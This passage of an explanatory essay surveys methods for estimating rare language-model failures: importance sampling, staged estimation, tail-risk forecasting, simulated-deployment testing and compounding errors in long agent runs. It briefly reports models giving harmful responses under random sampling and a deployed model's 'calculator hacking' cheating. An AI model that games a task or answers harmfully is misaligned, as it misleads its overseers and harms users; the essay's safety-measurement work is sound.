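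The number of replaced tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. A writer could turn a 1,000-token question about gardening into one about something else with 136 replacements, so an error at that distance is not much like an error on an image with invisible changes.

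For text, the reliable fraction would be more useful if it required the rule to hold for every prompt with the same meaning. Models can be fragile in this sense too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to mislead the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Talagrand's inequality doesn't predict this effect or limit its size.

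Distance matters even less when someone attacks a chatbot, because the attacker usually has no original prompt to stay close to. The attacker needs to find only one violating prompt, like the unrestricted attacker that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

### Finding failures that sampling misses

For ordinary use, we can estimate the compliance fraction by sampling. The number of samples needed depends on how rare failures are, but not on the length of the prompt. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 10^−5 with a standard error of 10^−6 takes about 10 million samples.

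Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with less computation, using models with one, two and four layers. For each model and input distribution, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 rare output tokens to test methods limited to 65,536 runs.

Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, where the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts for only a thousandth as much. One version chose each token independently, favouring those that raised the target's score. Another used a random walk that could also find combinations of tokens that worked together. The independent version did better on smaller models and the random walk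 on larger ones.

Importance sampling has to find some inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton point out that this would be hopeless for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given code. But the probability of any particular code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

They therefore also tried a method that doesn't require observing the target output. It splits the model's internal signals for each input into two parts, then recombines every first part with every second part. This turns n inputs into n² artificial combinations, enough to estimate much smaller probabilities. The method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

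*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that both approaches have weaknesses at the lowest probabilities. Importance sampling often finds no example and estimates the probability as zero. Recombination tends to overestimate it, because the two parts of the signal are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative approaches the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the internal signals with the highest target scores, generates variations of them that score at least as high, and then raises the threshold. The final probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage. For example, nine stages that each keep a tenth of the signals would give an estimate of 10^−9. The stages don't need to be independent, because each share is a conditional probability. When overestimates and underestimates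 were penalized about equally, the method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination could still be better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, since it tended to overestimate.

These experiments used small models and single-token outputs. Kim and colleagues tested three larger models on school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers in fixed templates. The failures clustered strongly. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. On other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of failures for a Qwen model and 81% for a Gemini model.

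Because of this clustering, a sampler can learn which values cause trouble and concentrate on them. In the best case, this sampling reduced the number of model runs by a factor of 156. It also revealed differences between models that an ordinary test would miss. On one template, one model failed on 0.025% of problems and another on 0.061%.

### When the same prompt can pass or fail

Chatbots usually choose their output tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a compliant response one time and a violation the next. Each prompt then has some probability of producing a violation, and the compliance fraction is an average over both prompts and responses.

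Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Importance sampling on responses instead of prompts reduced the number of samples needed to estimate these probabilities. The method altered the model's internal signals to make harmful responses more common, then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 10^−4.

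*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model rather than an altered one. The method periodically shifts effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

An estimate can be precise but apply to the wrong distribution of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generated prompts by converting random Gaussian numbers into tokens, then estimated how often models gave extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often these failures happen in use.

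### Failures at deployment scale

ChatGPT alone receives 2 billion prompts a day, according to a count cited by Angell and colleagues. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a billion produces an average of two failures a day, or about 730 a year. The yearly average is the same even if failures cluster, in which case there may be many on one day and none for weeks.

Testing directly for such a low rate is impractical because it would take about 3 billion prompts without a failure, more than ChatGPT receives in a day at that volume.

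*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore extrapolates from small tests. It measures the probability of an undesired response to each test prompt, even if that probability is tiny, and then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

Suppose the riskiest one in 100 prompts has a failure probability of at least e^−10, or about 0.005%, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has at least e^−8, or about 0.03%. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a fifth, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another fifth each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It would therefore predict a failure probability of about e^−5.1, or 0.6%, for the riskiest prompt in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason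 to expect such a pattern, but doesn't guarantee it.

Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

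Small risks also add up. If prompt i has failure probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

Multiplying the probabilities that each prompt doesn't fail is reasonable here because the model generates each response separately. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or when attackers adapt to the model.

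OpenAI has tried to test models on the distribution of prompts that users actually send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

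The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, rather than to changes in what users ask. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were usually more accurate when a rate changed substantially.

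This approach gets much closer to the right measure than random tokens do, but it can't detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues put their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 30,000 times one in a billion.

### Calculating a failure rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate such probabilities by analysing how a network works instead of running it on samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, so that its probability is 10^−18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to detect it, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. The product argument is valid here because someone has first established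 from the network's structure that the conditions are independent.

Real networks are much more complicated. The best results so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), are for networks with random weights. The method starts with Gaussian inputs and calculates the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of each layer's signals from those of the previous layer.

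In one test, the networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the rare event was a signal in the last hidden layer exceeding a threshold. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method's typical error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about 2 in a million. Plain sampling would almost always have estimated their probability as zero.

The method has good guarantees only for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks remain an open problem, as do inputs, such as real text, that have no simple mathematical description. So nobody can yet use it to certify a one-in-a-billion failure rate for a chatbot.

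### Long agent runs

An AI agent may take thousands of steps to complete a task, such as running commands and editing files. If each step independently breaks a rule with probability p, the chance of getting through T steps without a violation is

(1 − p)^T

For p = 10^−4 and T = 10,000, this is 37%.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same formula in talks in 2023 to argue that language models are unreliable at generating long texts. If every token has a fixed chance of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that the answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. Critics replied that errors are correlated and that a model can correct its mistakes.

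Both replies can make a large difference. Suppose 1% of tasks are hard and cause an error in one step out of 100, while the other 99% cause none. The average error rate is still 10^−4 per step, but at least 99% of runs have no errors. If errors are instead independent, but the agent repairs 99% of them before they do damage, the chance of a successful 10,000-step run rises from 37% to 99%.

Recent results don't fit a high, constant rate of fatal errors. Kim and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro got perfect scores on the 2025 AIME, a difficult 30-problem mathematics competition. If each solution took 10,000 tokens and every token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of ruining the answer, the probability of a perfect score would be about one in 10 trillion.

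Correction works less well when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Kim and colleagues had each model solve a problem several times and took the most common answer. This removed many random errors but left the systematic ones, such as a multiplication that one model kept getting wrong.

Some violations also can't be corrected. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can fix it and still complete the task. But if the rule is "never delete the customer's data", restoring the data doesn't undo the violation. For such rules, the chance of completing a run without a violation is exactly the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step, given that none has happened before. This chance falls exponentially with the number of steps if the conditional risk stays above some fixed level, but it can level off if the risk becomes small enough after the first few steps.

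*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to agents and trains them so that their results on a small set of new tasks better predict their worst failures in deployment.
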